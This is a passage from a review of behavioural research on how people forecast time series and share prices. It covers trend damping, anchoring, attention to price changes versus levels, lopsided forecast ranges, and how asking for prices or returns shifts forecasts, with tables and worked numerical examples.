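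Participants could look through 100,000 past values before making 60 forecasts at horizons of 1 to 50 periods. They earned 50 cents for each forecast that came within 10 units of the outcome. The researchers then worked out which of several statistical models best matched each person's forecasts. By this measure, the median participant recognised about 60% of the fast reversal and none of the slow one. A random walk was the best match for 12% of people who saw the fast series and 29% of those who saw the slow one.

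A simpler comparison that doesn't assign participants a model gives a similar answer. For every extra 10 units of change in the best forecast, participants predicted about 6 more units of change in the fast series and 0.9 more in the slow one. Predictions for the slow series were almost unrelated to what was going to happen.

Anchoring on the last value without adjusting would produce this result, but it seems more likely that people didn't see the pattern, because each step of the slow reversal is smaller and harder to distinguish from noise. Beshears and colleagues found that people struggled more with slower processes even when the steps were equally large, so step size isn't the only difficulty.

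The slow series roughly follows the pattern that Moskowitz, Ooi and Pedersen found in futures markets, where returns persist for up to a year and then partly reverse. On a daily chart, that reversal would begin about 250 data points after the original move. If people miss a reversal that takes 50 periods even when they can look through as much history as they like, they are unlikely to spot this slower one by eye.

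### Trend damping

When a series has a steady trend, people tend to underestimate how much it will keep rising or falling, which is a different mistake. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, found this when they gave 350 MBA students 18 series that differed in trend, randomness and presentation. The students responded to trends differently from a simple regression, which draws the best straight line through the data. Many later experiments also found that people underestimate the rise or fall.

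Whether a forecast damps a trend depends on the series. Suppose someone sees a share price go from 106 to 110 and forecasts 112. They have damped the trend if the price is rising by 4 a month, because they should have forecast 114. But if the price follows a random walk, they have extrapolated a trend that doesn't exist. People can therefore damp trends in the laboratory and still expect trends to continue in markets, where the evidence justifies at most a very small weight on the last change.

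Damping is usually explained as under-adjustment, in which people start from the last value or the average of the series and adjust too little for the trend. If this is right, damping should shrink as the trend gets shallower, because there is less to adjust for, and disappear when the series is flat. People should never forecast a steeper trend than the data show.

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, looked for such forecasts, which they call anti-damping. In their first experiment, people saw 50 past sales figures on a chart and marked the next eight. Some series rose faster and faster, and others rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Harvey and Reimers analysed 662 of the 793 sets of data they received, after removing repeat participants and people with outlying forecasts. People damped most of the accelerating series. For the two that levelled off, they forecast too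 much growth, which under-adjustment can't explain.

The second experiment used straight lines, and participants were paid for accuracy. Each of the 243 people in the analysis saw either a shallow group of five lines or a steep group, and two of the lines appeared in both groups. The slopes in the table are in pixels per period.

| Group | True slope | Forecast slope, low noise | Forecast slope, high noise |
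| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow | 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| Shallow | 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| Shallow | 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 |
| Shallow | 3.0 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Shallow | 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.15 |
| Steep | 3.0 | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| Steep | 3.8 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| Steep | 4.6 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| Steep | 5.4 | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| Steep | 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 |

For the shallowest line, people forecast a slope about one and a half times as steep as the true one when there was little noise and twice as steep when there was more. For the steepest line, they forecast too shallow a slope. Their forecasts for the same line also varied with the other lines they saw. With high noise, the average forecast for a line with a slope of 3.0 was 2.78 in the shallow group and 3.51 in the steep group.

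This suggests that people mix the slope they see with a slope they consider typical. Within each group, the true slope rose by 3.2 from the shallowest line to the steepest. With low noise, the forecast slope rose by about three-quarters of that amount. With high noise, it rose by only 61% of that amount in the shallow group and 43% in the steep group. Relying more on a typical slope when the data are noisy is sensible, because the slope on the screen is then less certain. The more accurate number got more weight for the same reason in the example of the analyst and the current price.

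The other series in the experiment don't seem to be the only source of the typical slope. In the table, the line with a slope of 4.6 was exactly average for its group, yet with low noise people forecast a slope of 4.15. If the other series were the only source, trend damping would be a product of how psychologists design their studies. Most early experiments mixed rising and falling trends, so the average trend was close to flat and would have pulled all the forecasts towards it.

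Harvey and Reimers tested this directly by showing each person a single series. They kept 965 of the 1,265 participants in the analysis. People still damped the straight and accelerating series, regardless of which participants the researchers excluded. They also forecast too much growth for the series that levelled off, but this result was clear only under the main exclusion rule. It was barely significant when the researchers removed only extreme forecasts (*p* = 0.048) and absent when they kept everyone.

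Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to the trends they meet in everyday life. Populations, tumours and sales of new technologies often grow quickly at first, then level off as they run out of room or resources. Someone used to such growth would expect a steep trend to weaken. They would expect a shallow one to be steeper than it looks, because typical growth is steeper. Forecasting competitions that covered 1,001 and 3,003 real series support the first expectation, because damping the trend made statistical forecasts more accurate, particularly at longer horizons.

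A study of food prices by Gideon Keren, which Harvey and Reimers also discuss, fits this explanation well. Keren showed people in Canada and Israel a table of prices that had risen exponentially over four years and asked them to continue it. Both groups forecast too low, but the Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, underestimated by much less. The two groups could have differed in other ways, but under-adjustment gives no reason to expect this difference. If share prices work the same way, investors who have lived through long booms should damp rising trends less than others do. Harvey and Reimers leave open whether people apply what they know about trends in one kind of quantity to another.

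Adaptation has not fully replaced under-adjustment as an explanation. The most reliable evidence of anti-damping comes from experiments in which people saw several series, so the other series could have caused it. In the single-series experiment, the only reliable effect was damping, which under-adjustment also predicts. People may therefore adjust too little and also be influenced by other series they have just seen. Adaptation is simpler because it explains both damping and anti-damping with one process, but a single-series experiment with a shallow straight line would test it better.

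Adaptation can also be explained as anchoring. Harvey and Reimers acknowledge in a footnote that the trend people expect could itself be a mental anchor, from which they adjust part of the way towards the trend they see. Someone who expects a slope of 2.2, sees one of 0.6 and adjusts three-quarters of the way will forecast 1.0, close to the 0.89 in the table. Sensibly combining past experience with new data involves the same arithmetic. Calling the expected slope an anchor adds nothing to the prediction unless researchers can say in advance what that slope is. Harvey and Reimers object similarly to a model in which people can adjust too much as well as too little, because it could fit any result and so would predict nothing without further assumptions.

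### Forecasts of real series

Most of these experiments used artificial data. *The anchor and adjustment heuristic in time-series forecasting* (1995) used a database of real series to test whether people start at the last value and adjust too little. Participants often adjusted too much, and the paper concludes that the heuristic does not describe how people forecast such series.

This seems to contradict the results on persistence, in which people stayed too close to the last value. The difference may lie in how much adjustment the series required. In the artificial series with low persistence, the best forecast was far from the last value, so people could easily adjust too little. Many real series change slowly, and when the best forecast is only slightly different from the last value, even a small adjustment can be too large. People who expect typical growth will adjust too much whenever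 a real series is flatter than usual, as they did with the shallow lines.

Random variation in people's forecasts could also contribute to apparent overadjustment. Theocharis and Harvey review evidence that people add noise to their forecasts, perhaps to make them look more like the rest of the series. Suppose the last value is 110 and the best forecast is 111. A person who aims for 111 but adds or subtracts 4 will forecast 115 or 107, both further from 110 than they should be. The average of many such forecasts would still be right, so a study that measures the size of individual adjustments could find overadjustment in people with no consistent tendency to adjust too much.

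### Changing the starting point

Researchers can change where people start without changing the series. Bolger and Harvey's results suggested that people who make several forecasts in a row use each one as the anchor for the next. If so, an error in the first forecast would carry over into the others. To prevent this, Theocharis and Harvey asked some participants to forecast the most distant of five periods first. In their first experiment, 120 students each continued four kinds of series. Across two experiments, starting with the most distant period made forecasts more accurate, especially those for later periods.

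The result supports the idea that earlier forecasts serve as anchors, but people probably don't apply the last-change rule to them literally. Someone who keeps adding half of the latest change would continue 106, 110 with 112, 113 and 113.5, so the forecasts would quickly level off. In Harvey and Reimers's experiment with straight lines, however, the average forecasts also formed roughly straight lines, so people seem to choose an amount and add it each time.

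The anchor may also depend on whether people see the numbers one at a time or all together. In *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, Kusev and colleagues found that people relied more on recent values when they saw the values one at a time. This made their forecasts of the next value more accurate but did not improve their estimates of the average. Suppose a series runs 90, 94, 98, 102, 106, 110, so the trend points to 114. Someone who starts at the average of all six values, 100, and goes three-quarters of the way to 114 will forecast 110.5. Someone who starts at the average of the last three, 106, and goes the same share of the way will forecast 112.

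Their adaptive anchoring model reproduces both the forecasts and the estimates of the average. It fitted people's answers better than a linear regression model and outperformed two standard forecasting methods, which could not account for the estimates of the average. But these are statistical methods, so beating them doesn't show that anchoring explains the answers better than adaptation does. The model's main advantage is that it links the starting point to something researchers can control. However, any model in which people adjust too little from an average of past values will have trouble explaining forecasts for shallow trends, because that average lies below a rising trend line and people sometimes forecast above the line.

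The design of a chart can have a similar effect. *Bars, lines and points* (Reimers and Harvey, 2022) reviews an experiment in which people forecast the annual number of hurricanes. Forecasts were closer to the last value when a line connected the past values than when the chart showed separate points. In another experiment it reviews, people underestimated trends much more in tables than in graphs. In Reimers and Harvey's own four experiments, with more than 4,000 people, forecasts were lower for bar charts than for lines or points.

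Adaptation alone doesn't easily explain these differences, since people assigned at random to different charts should have similar experience of trends. A line may lead people to see the values as more closely connected than they are. Newspapers and websites use both bars and lines for many kinds of data, but nearly always show share prices and exchange rates as lines.

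## Attention to changes and attention to levels

Suppose a share has cost 100, 104, 106 and 110 in successive months. Someone who looks at the prices sees a usual level of about 105, so 110 seems high and a fall seems likely. Someone who looks at the changes of +4, +2 and +4 may expect another rise of about 3, to 113. Both people expect next month to resemble the past.

The psychologist Paul Andreassen proposed in the late 1980s that people who attend to price changes expect a move to continue, while people who attend to price levels expect the price to return to its usual level. In the forecasting formula, attention to changes raises *b*, the weight on the last change, and attention to levels raises *a*, the weight on the gap to the reference level. His audience included economists, because he was one of the psychologists who met regularly with the small group that founded behavioural finance,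 as De Bondt, Muradoglu and colleagues (2008) recount in *Behavioral Finance: Quo Vadis?*

If Andreassen was right, anchoring could produce both beliefs. Everyone would start from a typical number and adjust too little, but some would start from a typical change and others from a typical price. Researchers could also predict which anchor people will use, because they can control what people look at. However, the hypothesis doesn't require anchoring, because someone who expects the next number to resemble the ones in view would make much the same forecasts.

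Attention to changes should lead to trend-following only if the changes resemble each other. If a price moves by +4, −3, +2 and −3, the average change is zero, and someone attending to the changes has no trend to continue.

### Trading on prices and on news

Andreassen tested his ideas with simulations in which people traded shares as prices moved. He took selling after a rise and buying after a fall as a sign that a person expected the move to reverse. In work he published in 1988, some participants saw prices and others saw price changes. Those who saw prices traded as if they expected a stronger reversal.

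Trades measure belief only indirectly, since a person might sell after a rise to secure a profit while still expecting the price to go up. But profit-taking alone wouldn't explain why the display affected trading.

He had also argued in 1987 that news can make a price move seem lasting. If a share rises and a newspaper credits a successful product, readers may expect the product to keep selling, whereas an unexplained rise looks more like a temporary fluctuation. In his simulation, participants who saw news stories that fitted the price moves were less inclined to buy after falls and sell after rises than those who saw only prices.

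News may affect forecasts differently from a display of price changes, because it gives people a reason to expect the move to last. A reader convinced by that reason can forecast a further rise without anchoring on the last one. The reason may still predict the next price poorly, since journalists often look for good news after a rise and bad news after a fall.

*Portfolio Managers' and Novices' Forecasts of Risk and Return* (Muradoglu, 2002) summarises a 1990 simulation in which Andreassen again studied news. Andreassen argued that people may give any piece of information more weight when it becomes more salient, meaning it draws more attention. Overreaction therefore need not occur because recent news reduces the influence of earlier information, which was a common explanation. On this view, an old price could regain its influence if something drew attention to it.

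### A smoothing model with a variable trend

Andreassen and Stephen Kraus turned the hypothesis into a forecasting model in *Judgmental extrapolation and the salience of change* (1990). They based it on exponential smoothing, a statistical method that updates an estimate a little each time a new value arrives. In the standard version with a trend, a forecaster keeps a running estimate of the price level and another of the trend, and updates both each month:

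**new level = *p* × latest price + (1 − *p*) × previous forecast**

**new trend = *q* × (new level − old level) + (1 − *q*) × old trend**

**next forecast = new level + new trend**

The level parameter *p* sets how far the forecaster moves towards the latest price, and the trend parameter *q* sets how quickly the forecaster comes to believe in a trend. Andreassen and Kraus proposed that *q* is higher when successive changes are more salient.

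The table applies the method to the share that rose from 100 to 110. Both forecasters start with a level of 100 and no trend. Both have a *p* of 0.5, but one has a *q* of 0.1 and the other 0.8.

| Price | Level (*q* = 0.1) | Trend | Next forecast | Level (*q* = 0.8) | Trend | Next forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 104 | 102 | 0.2 | 102.2 | 102 | 1.6 | 103.6 |
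| 106 | 104.1 | 0.4 | 104.5 | 104.8 | 2.6 | 107.4 |
| 110 | 107.2 | 0.7 | 107.9 | 108.7 | 3.6 | 112.3 |

When the price reaches 104, both forecasters raise their level by 2, half the gap between the new price and their forecast of 100. The first, with the low trend parameter, takes a tenth of that rise as the trend, which gives 0.2. The second takes four-fifths, which gives 1.6. Two months later, when the price is 110, the first forecasts a fall to 107.9 and the second a rise to 112.3, although they differ only in the trend parameter.

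The expected fall also depends on the level parameter. If *p* were 1, both forecasters would use the latest price as their level, and even the one with the low trend parameter would forecast a small rise, to 110.9. So the model predicts a reversal only for people who give little attention to changes and some weight to older prices.

Forecasters can also switch from expecting reversal to expecting continuation without shifting their attention. Suppose the price starts at 100 and rises by exactly 4 every month. The forecaster whose trend parameter, *q*, stays at 0.1 will predict a fall after each of the first eight rises, because the estimated level lags behind the price. By the ninth rise, the estimated trend has grown enough to outweigh the lag, and the forecaster predicts a further rise.

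### Testing the model

Andreassen and Kraus first tested the salience hypothesis on series that grew exponentially. In a series such as 100, 120, 144 and 173, each value is 20% higher than the last, so the next should be about 207. People's forecasts for such series are usually too low, as they were for Keren's food prices. People forecast more accurately when Andreassen and Kraus framed the task so that they focused on the changes, as we would expect if focusing on changes raised the trend parameter.

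This is good evidence that attention matters, because the framing did not alter the data. It doesn't show that the people who focused less on changes expected a reversal. The framing may also have helped people notice that the changes were getting larger, which they could otherwise have missed. Putting more weight on changes improved accuracy only because the trend was real.

Andreassen and Kraus then ran two investment simulations in which they varied the price changes. Participants became more likely to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell when they had seen more changes of a similar kind, when the changes varied little, or when the average change was large. Andreassen and Kraus had predicted all three effects, reasoning that such changes are more salient.

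But a statistician would take the same things into account when deciding whether a trend exists. The usual test divides the average change by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of their number. Suppose a price rises by 2 a month on average and the monthly changes have a standard deviation of 4. After four months the standard error is 2, so the average rise is one standard error above zero and could easily be luck. After 16 months the standard error is 1, so the average rise is two standard errors above zero. A smaller standard deviation or a larger average rise would also strengthen the evidence. So participants in the simulations may have been judging sensibly whether there was a trend, without any change in what caught their attention.

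The framing and display experiments are better tests of the attention hypothesis because they avoid this problem. However, Andreassen's experiments used small groups of people with little investment experience, and no large direct replication seems to exist. Muradoglu points out that such studies assume that anyone given an investment task represents the typical investor.

Newer experiments test parts of the idea. In the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, clicking on an older value moved people's forecasts closer to the long-run mean, which supports the claim about levels. Glaser and colleagues found that people who saw charts of returns had lower expectations than people who saw charts of prices. This result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, at least for rising prices, because attention to a series of gains should have raised expectations.

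In an investment experiment by Andries, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), participants saw the history of a risky asset together with a signal that helped predict its returns in some rounds, chosen at random. Participants extrapolated from past returns when they thought the signal was useless, but the same people used the signal and stopped extrapolating when they thought it was predictive. Their trend-following therefore depended on what other information they considered worth using and was not a fixed trait. However, a useful signal gives people a good reason to ignore past returns, so the result doesn't show that salience alone would have the same effect.

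Salient changes don't always lead people to trade with the trend. In *Attention to Extreme Returns*, Gödker and Lukas (2021) tracked participants' eye movements while they chose shares. Participants were more likely to buy shares that had recently suffered extreme losses than shares with milder losses, and visual attention accounted for at least part of the difference. Gödker and Lukas found no comparable pattern for gains. If salient falls made people expect further falls, the shares with extreme losses should have been less popular. Some participants may have expected a rebound, but others may have bought a share because they noticed it, without forming any clear forecast. Andreassen's trading results are ambiguous in the same way.

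### De Bondt's forecasts and ranges

Researchers can ask people for forecasts directly instead of inferring their beliefs from trades. In *Betting on trends*, De Bondt (1993) collected nearly 38,000 forecasts of stock prices and exchange rates from non-experts. They expected apparent trends to continue, so they were optimistic when prices had been rising and pessimistic when prices had been falling.

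De Bondt also asked how uncertain people were. Their probability ranges were lopsided, extending further from the forecast on the side opposite the trend, which De Bondt called hedging. After a rise, for example, someone might forecast 114 and give a range of 103 to 118, which extends 11 points below the forecast and 4 above it.

He explained it with two anchors, past price changes for the best guess and past price levels for the range. Zhu, Wang and Goddard (2022), in *A New Hedging Hypothesis Regarding Prediction Interval Formation in Stock Price Forecasting*, describe the process in three steps. Suppose a price has risen from 90 to 110 in steps of 4, so that its average is 100:

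1. The forecaster adds the usual change to the last price, which gives a best guess of 114.
2. The forecaster puts an even range around the guess, such as 104 to 124.
3. The forecaster moves both ends of the range towards the average past price and leaves the guess alone. If each end moves a quarter of the way to 100, the range becomes 103 to 118.

A simple measure of skew is the distance from the guess to the top of the range minus the distance from the guess to the bottom. Here it is 4 − 11, or −7. If both ends move the same fraction of the way to the average, the skew is −2 times that fraction times the guess minus the average, with the subtraction done first. Under the theory, a range should therefore lean further downwards the higher the guess is above past prices.

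On this account, a single person attends to both changes and levels and uses each for a different part of the answer. That would fit Andreassen's idea, but the evidence is weaker than it would seem from the number of forecasts, because each person gave many of them. Muradoglu describes De Bondt's groups as similar in size to her own group of 45 students, and reports that the skew in his data was not statistically significant. De Bondt acknowledged that finance students might not represent typical investors, and that he had not controlled for everything besides past prices that could affect their forecasts.

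### A partial replication in Istanbul

Muradoglu repeated the experiment with 35 stock market professionals and 45 students in Turkey. They saw 24 weekly prices for each of six unnamed shares. The prices were rescaled segments of the Istanbul stock index from three rising and three falling periods. The table shows the professionals' average expected price changes, in standard deviations of the weekly price change. The last two columns separate the rise they expected on average from their response to the trend, which is half the difference between their forecasts in rising and falling markets.

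| Horizon | After rising prices | After falling prices | Average of the two | Response to trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 0.28 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 4 weeks | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 12 weeks | 2.06 | 0.68 | 1.37 | 0.69 |

At one and four weeks, the professionals expected both rises and falls to continue, as De Bondt's students had. At twelve weeks they expected prices to rise even after a fall, which Muradoglu interprets as a belief in reversal only in falling markets. A simpler explanation is that they expected Turkish share prices to rise over time, whatever the recent trend. Inflation was high, and the index had risen by as much as 350% in one year. If we allow for this general rise, the professionals still followed the trend at twelve weeks. Muradoglu herself suggests that they may have anchored on a long-run average return.

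Participants also took home forms for forecasting the actual index and shares of their choice. None predicted a fall in the index after it had risen, but about half predicted a rise after one- and two-week falls, and 82% did so after a twelve-week fall. General optimism would also produce this pattern. The forecasts for individual shares are harder to interpret, because people may have chosen shares they expected to do well.

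The ranges contradicted De Bondt's theory, which predicted that past price levels would pull them down after rises. They were skewed upwards after both rises and falls, and often more so after rises. Measuring the ranges in money may explain some of the upward skew. Someone who thinks a share price of 100 is as likely to be multiplied by 1.5 as divided by it will give a range of 67 to 150, which extends further above 100 than below it. Such ranges are reasonable in a very volatile market, but they don't explain why the skew was often greater after rises.

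### Two anchors or a plain hedge

A forecaster could produce De Bondt's lopsided ranges without thinking about old prices. Someone who forecasts a rise from 110 to 114 might extend the range downwards in case the rise doesn't happen. If forecasters are hedging this way, the skew should depend on the gap between the forecast and the last price. If they are using two anchors instead, it should depend on the gap between the forecast and the average past price.

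In a steady trend the two explanations make the same prediction, because the last price and the average are on the same side of the forecast. Their predictions differ when someone expects a rebound. Suppose a price has fallen from 130 to 110, with an average of 120, and a forecaster expects it to recover to 114. Someone who is only hedging would leave more room below 114, towards the last price, while someone who anchors the range on past prices would leave more room above it, towards the average.

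In *The asymmetry of judgemental confidence intervals in time series forecasting*, O'Connor and colleagues (2001) found that people generally gave lopsided ranges, many of them grossly so. The position of the forecast relative to the last value strongly influenced the direction and size of the skew, which fits plain hedging. Zhu and colleagues compared the influence of hedging with that of anchoring on past price levels. They asked 65 students to forecast prices 13 months ahead from charts of 48 monthly values, and they analysed 16,186 forecasts of the German stock index by professional analysts. In both groups, ranges leaned further down when people expected a larger rise, and also when the price had risen more in the past, even after the researchers controlled for the expected rise. Plain hedging accounts for the first relationship, but anchoring on past price levels better explains the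 second.

Random errors in forecasts could partly explain the relationship with the expected rise. Suppose a student has a range of 100 to 120 in mind and means to forecast 110, but writes 113. The expected rise is now 3 points larger and the range extends further below the forecast than above it, which makes it look as if the student is hedging. The relationship with past prices is less open to this objection, so it gives the two-anchor theory some support. But that relationship was mostly not significant when Zhu and colleagues asked 42 students to forecast the British stock index one week ahead, and Muradoglu's results suggest the opposite.

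In the chart survey, students expected smaller rises from prices that had risen more, so the skew appeared without the trend-following guesses that De Bondt had found alongside it. The longer price history and forecast horizon may have drawn students' attention to price levels, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

Zhu and colleagues were mainly interested in another possible anchor, the forecast that a person thinks others will make. Ranges did lean towards these forecasts, but random errors cause the same problem here, because a forecast that is accidentally too high is also further above what the forecaster thinks others expect. To look for a causal effect, they asked 134 students to recall either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, since earlier work suggested that feeling powerful makes people less attentive to others' views. The ranges of students in the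 low-power group fitted the hypothesis better, and the researchers describe this as indirect evidence.

*The decrease in confidence with forecast extremity* (Sonsino and Roth, 2025), the most recent study of De Bondt's hedging, uses chief financial officers' forecasts of annual US stock returns and four experiments. Sonsino and Roth found that people were less confident in forecasts further from zero, in either direction, and hedged them more. A forecast of zero means no change from the current level, so these findings directly fit a plain hedge. They would also fit two anchors if the more extreme forecasts tended to be further from past price levels. People were still less confident in extreme forecasts when Sonsino and Roth made the ranges symmetrical, so the loss of confidence did not come from the skew alone.

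A lopsided range may also reflect what someone really believes. An investor might think that a rise to 114 is the most likely outcome but that a crash is more likely than a further surge. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, collected more than 13,300 forecast distributions from executives and found that the bottom of the range dropped when the market was more uncertain. Executives who worry about a crash would lower the bottom of their range without hedging a guess or anchoring on an old price. The surveyed executives' ranges were still far too narrow, since actual returns fell within their 80% ranges only 36% of the time. Lawrence and Makridakis found a related mistake among their MBA students, whose ranges depended heavily on the trend and too little on the randomness of the series.

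Whatever causes the skew, it affects how strongly a person seems to believe in a trend. Someone who forecasts 114 from a last price of 110 seems to expect the whole rise of 4 to repeat. But if their range is 103 to 118, its midpoint is 110.5, almost the same as the last price. A researcher who asks only for a best guess would count this person as a firm trend-follower, although they may not be confident enough to buy the share.

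## Asking for a price and asking for a return

The wording of a question can also make a person's belief in a trend look stronger or weaker. In *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts*, Glaser, Langer and colleagues (2005) gave about 250 German students the price histories of seven stocks. Half forecast a future price and half forecast the return, which should have produced equivalent answers.

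After rises, the students asked for returns gave higher forecasts than the price answers implied, and after falls they gave lower ones. If a share had risen to 110, one student might forecast a price of 111, a return of 0.9%, while another, asked for a return, might forecast 3%. If the share had fallen to 110, they might forecast 109 and −3%. Students looked like stronger trend-followers when asked for returns, although the price forecasts in this example also continue the trend.

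The students asked for returns also seemed more certain. Both groups gave ranges that were too narrow for how much share prices move, but the ranges were narrower for returns than for prices. Students with more financial education were less overconfident, and their forecasts depended less on which question they were asked.

Glaser and his co-authors also reviewed earlier research in their 2007 study. According to *Forecasting returns instead of prices exacerbates financial bubbles* (Hanaki, Hommes and colleagues, 2023), the review found that studies asking for returns or price changes had typically found trend-following, while studies asking for prices had found mean reversion. In *Expert Forecasts*, Glaser and Iliewa (2014) argue that almost every existing study fits this pattern. If they are right, some of the disagreement about whether people expect trends or reversals comes from differences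 in what the studies asked people to forecast.

But those studies also differed in their participants, price series and horizons. Asking for a price also doesn't always lead people to forecast a reversal. Bao, Corgnet and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, showed 81 students in Singapore 20 charts of real US share prices and asked for the price 30 days later. Students followed the trend more when the autocorrelation of the prices was higher, so their forecasts depended on the series as well as the question. Following the trend didn't help, since they predicted the direction no better than chance.

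### Crossing the chart with the question

The 2007 study showed everyone the same kind of chart. The later paper by Glaser and colleagues, on thinking about prices and returns, also varied the chart. Some students saw a line of past prices, and others saw bars for past monthly returns. Within each group, half forecast a price and half forecast a return. All of them could see the current price on the screen.

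In the first laboratory study, 179 students each saw 10 charts and received a flat fee of 4 euros. In the second, 169 students each saw 20 charts and received 21 euros if a randomly chosen forecast was more accurate than those of 80% of their session, and 6 euros otherwise. The researchers generated a year of monthly returns for each chart. The average return was 1.4% a month for half of the charts and −1.4% for the others, with a standard deviation of 5.9%. They showed the same data to one student in each of the four groups, so differences between the groups could not come from the data.

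The table gives the average forecast for the next month, with price forecasts converted into returns.

| Chart | Question | Flat-fee study | Bonus study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price line | Price | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| Price line | Return | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Return bars | Price | −1.2% | −0.6% |
| Return bars | Return | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Because the rising and falling charts balanced out, the average forecast should have been about zero. Students whose question matched their chart came close to that. Those who had to convert between prices and returns were too optimistic when they forecast returns and too pessimistic when they forecast prices.

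After controlling for students' characteristics, Glaser and colleagues estimate that asking for returns raised forecasts by 2.4 percentage points a month in the flat-fee study and 1.9 in the bonus study. Showing return charts lowered forecasts by 1.7 and 1.0 points, though the second effect was not quite significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.055). These effects are large, given that the true average return of every series was within 1.4% of zero.

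The way the question was asked also affected professionals' forecasts. Glaser and colleagues ran a field study with 212 members of the panel for the ZEW Financial Market Survey, a monthly survey of people at German banks, insurers and large companies. They had worked in finance for 23 years on average and could use any information they liked. In 12 rounds between September 2012 and June 2015, one randomly chosen group forecast the DAX, the main German share index, in points, and the other forecast its return. For the one-month horizon, the group asked for returns gave forecasts 1.1 percentage points higher than the returns implied by the other group's forecasts.

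Both groups also answered the survey's usual question, which asked for the DAX in points six months ahead, and their forecasts were almost identical. The gap in the experiment was larger, at 1.8 points, among professionals who regularly forecast the DAX at work in a format like the experiment's. This suggests that an unfamiliar format did not cause the gap, although people who usually work with returns may differ in other ways from those who usually work with prices.

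The gap between the return and price groups hardly grew with the forecast horizon. An extra 1.1% a month compounds to about 14% over a year, but when the professionals forecast a year ahead, the return group was only 1.8 points higher (*p* = 0.079). For forecasts three months ahead, return questions raised the students' answers by 3.0 points in the flat-fee study and 1.9 in the bonus study, little or no more than for forecasts one month ahead. If the question had made people believe in faster growth, the gap should have widened with time. The question may instead have changed the numbers they gave, much as scale distortion would, without making them more eager to buy.

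Surveys use both formats. Chief financial officers in Duke University's survey forecast returns, while forecasters in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Livingston Survey forecast price levels. If the Duke forecasts were more optimistic, a researcher would need to account for the difference in format before concluding that chief financial officers are more optimistic than the Livingston forecasters.

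### A conflict with the earlier study

In the 2007 study, return questions lowered forecasts after falls. In the later experiments, they raised forecasts whatever the past trend.

| Past year's return | Effect of asking for a return, flat-fee study | Bonus study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | +2.1 points | +1.5 points |
| Positive | +2.6 points | +2.5 points |

The effect was somewhat larger after rises, as we would expect if return questions also encouraged trend-following. But the difference between rising and falling years was not significant in the flat-fee study and only marginal in the bonus study (*t* = 1.9). Most of the effect was general optimism. The field study does not resolve the conflict, because the DAX rose by an average of 1.5% a month during the study, and both general optimism and stronger trend-following raise forecasts in a rising market.

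Glaser and colleagues point out that the earlier study used real price histories and sometimes showed the companies' names, so students could use what they knew about them. The trends on the simulated charts were also weak. An average return of 1.4% a month adds up to about 17% over a year, but random variation over the same period has a standard deviation of about 20 points, so roughly one chart in five moved against its true average. If the seven stocks in the earlier study had clearer trends, students would have had more to extrapolate, and a difference in how strongly they did so would have been easier to detect.

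### Which past returns people used

The formats also changed which part of the past year people used. Glaser and colleagues split each year into quarters and estimated how the forecast depended on the average monthly return in each quarter. The table shows how many points higher the forecast was when past monthly returns were one point higher, either in the latest quarter only or throughout the year (the sum of the four quarterly weights).

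| Chart | Question | Latest quarter, flat-fee study | Whole year, flat-fee study | Latest quarter, bonus study | Whole year, bonus study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price line | Price | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Price line | Return | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Return bars | Price | 0.47 | 1.16 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Return bars | Return | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

Among people who saw price charts and were asked for prices, only the latest quarter had a significant effect on forecasts. People who saw return charts and were asked for returns used returns from the whole year, and Glaser and colleagues think they were roughly averaging the bars on the chart. Past returns explained 18% to 20% of the variation in this second group's forecasts, compared with 4% to 8% in the other groups.

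All four groups extrapolated, though the group that saw and forecast prices did so less. After a year of steady gains of 1% a month, the weights from the bonus study add 0.35 points to the forecast in the price group and 0.86 in the return group. Both groups raise their forecasts in response to the gains, but a researcher who compared the two might conclude that price questions make people expect a reversal.

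People can also appear to expect a reversal when they are extrapolating from a shorter period. Suppose a share starts at 100, gains 2% a month for nine months and then loses 2% a month for three, which leaves it at about 112. Leaving aside each group's general optimism or pessimism, the bonus study's weights imply that people who see and forecast prices expect a fall of 0.35%, while people who see and forecast returns expect a rise of 0.32%. The first group is extrapolating the decline of the last three months, but its forecast looks like a belief in mean reversion because the price is still well above where it started.

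Which group was closer to being right depends on what a forecaster is assumed to know. Someone who knew how the researchers had generated the charts would know that the true average return was either 1.4% or −1.4%, so its variance was 1.96. The average of 12 monthly returns adds noise with a variance of 5.9² / 12, or 2.90. The best single weight on the past year's average return is then 1.96 / (1.96 + 2.90), or about 0.40, with 0.10 for each quarter. By this standard, the group that saw and forecast prices extrapolated by about the right amount but relied far too much on the latest quarter, while the group that saw and forecast returns extrapolated about twice as much as it should have. But the students didn't know the two possible averages. For someone with no prior idea of them, Glaser and colleagues consider the median return on the chart the best forecast, which implies a total weight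 close to 1.

The weights also help reconcile the results with Andreassen's display experiment, in which people who saw price changes traded as if they expected less reversal than people who saw prices. Compared with price charts, return charts lowered the average forecast but raised the total weight on past returns, for both questions and in both studies. So people who saw returns may have been more pessimistic overall and still have responded more strongly to trends. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Return charts lowered forecasts less after rising years than after falling ones, as we would expect if people were following trends more, but the difference was not significant.

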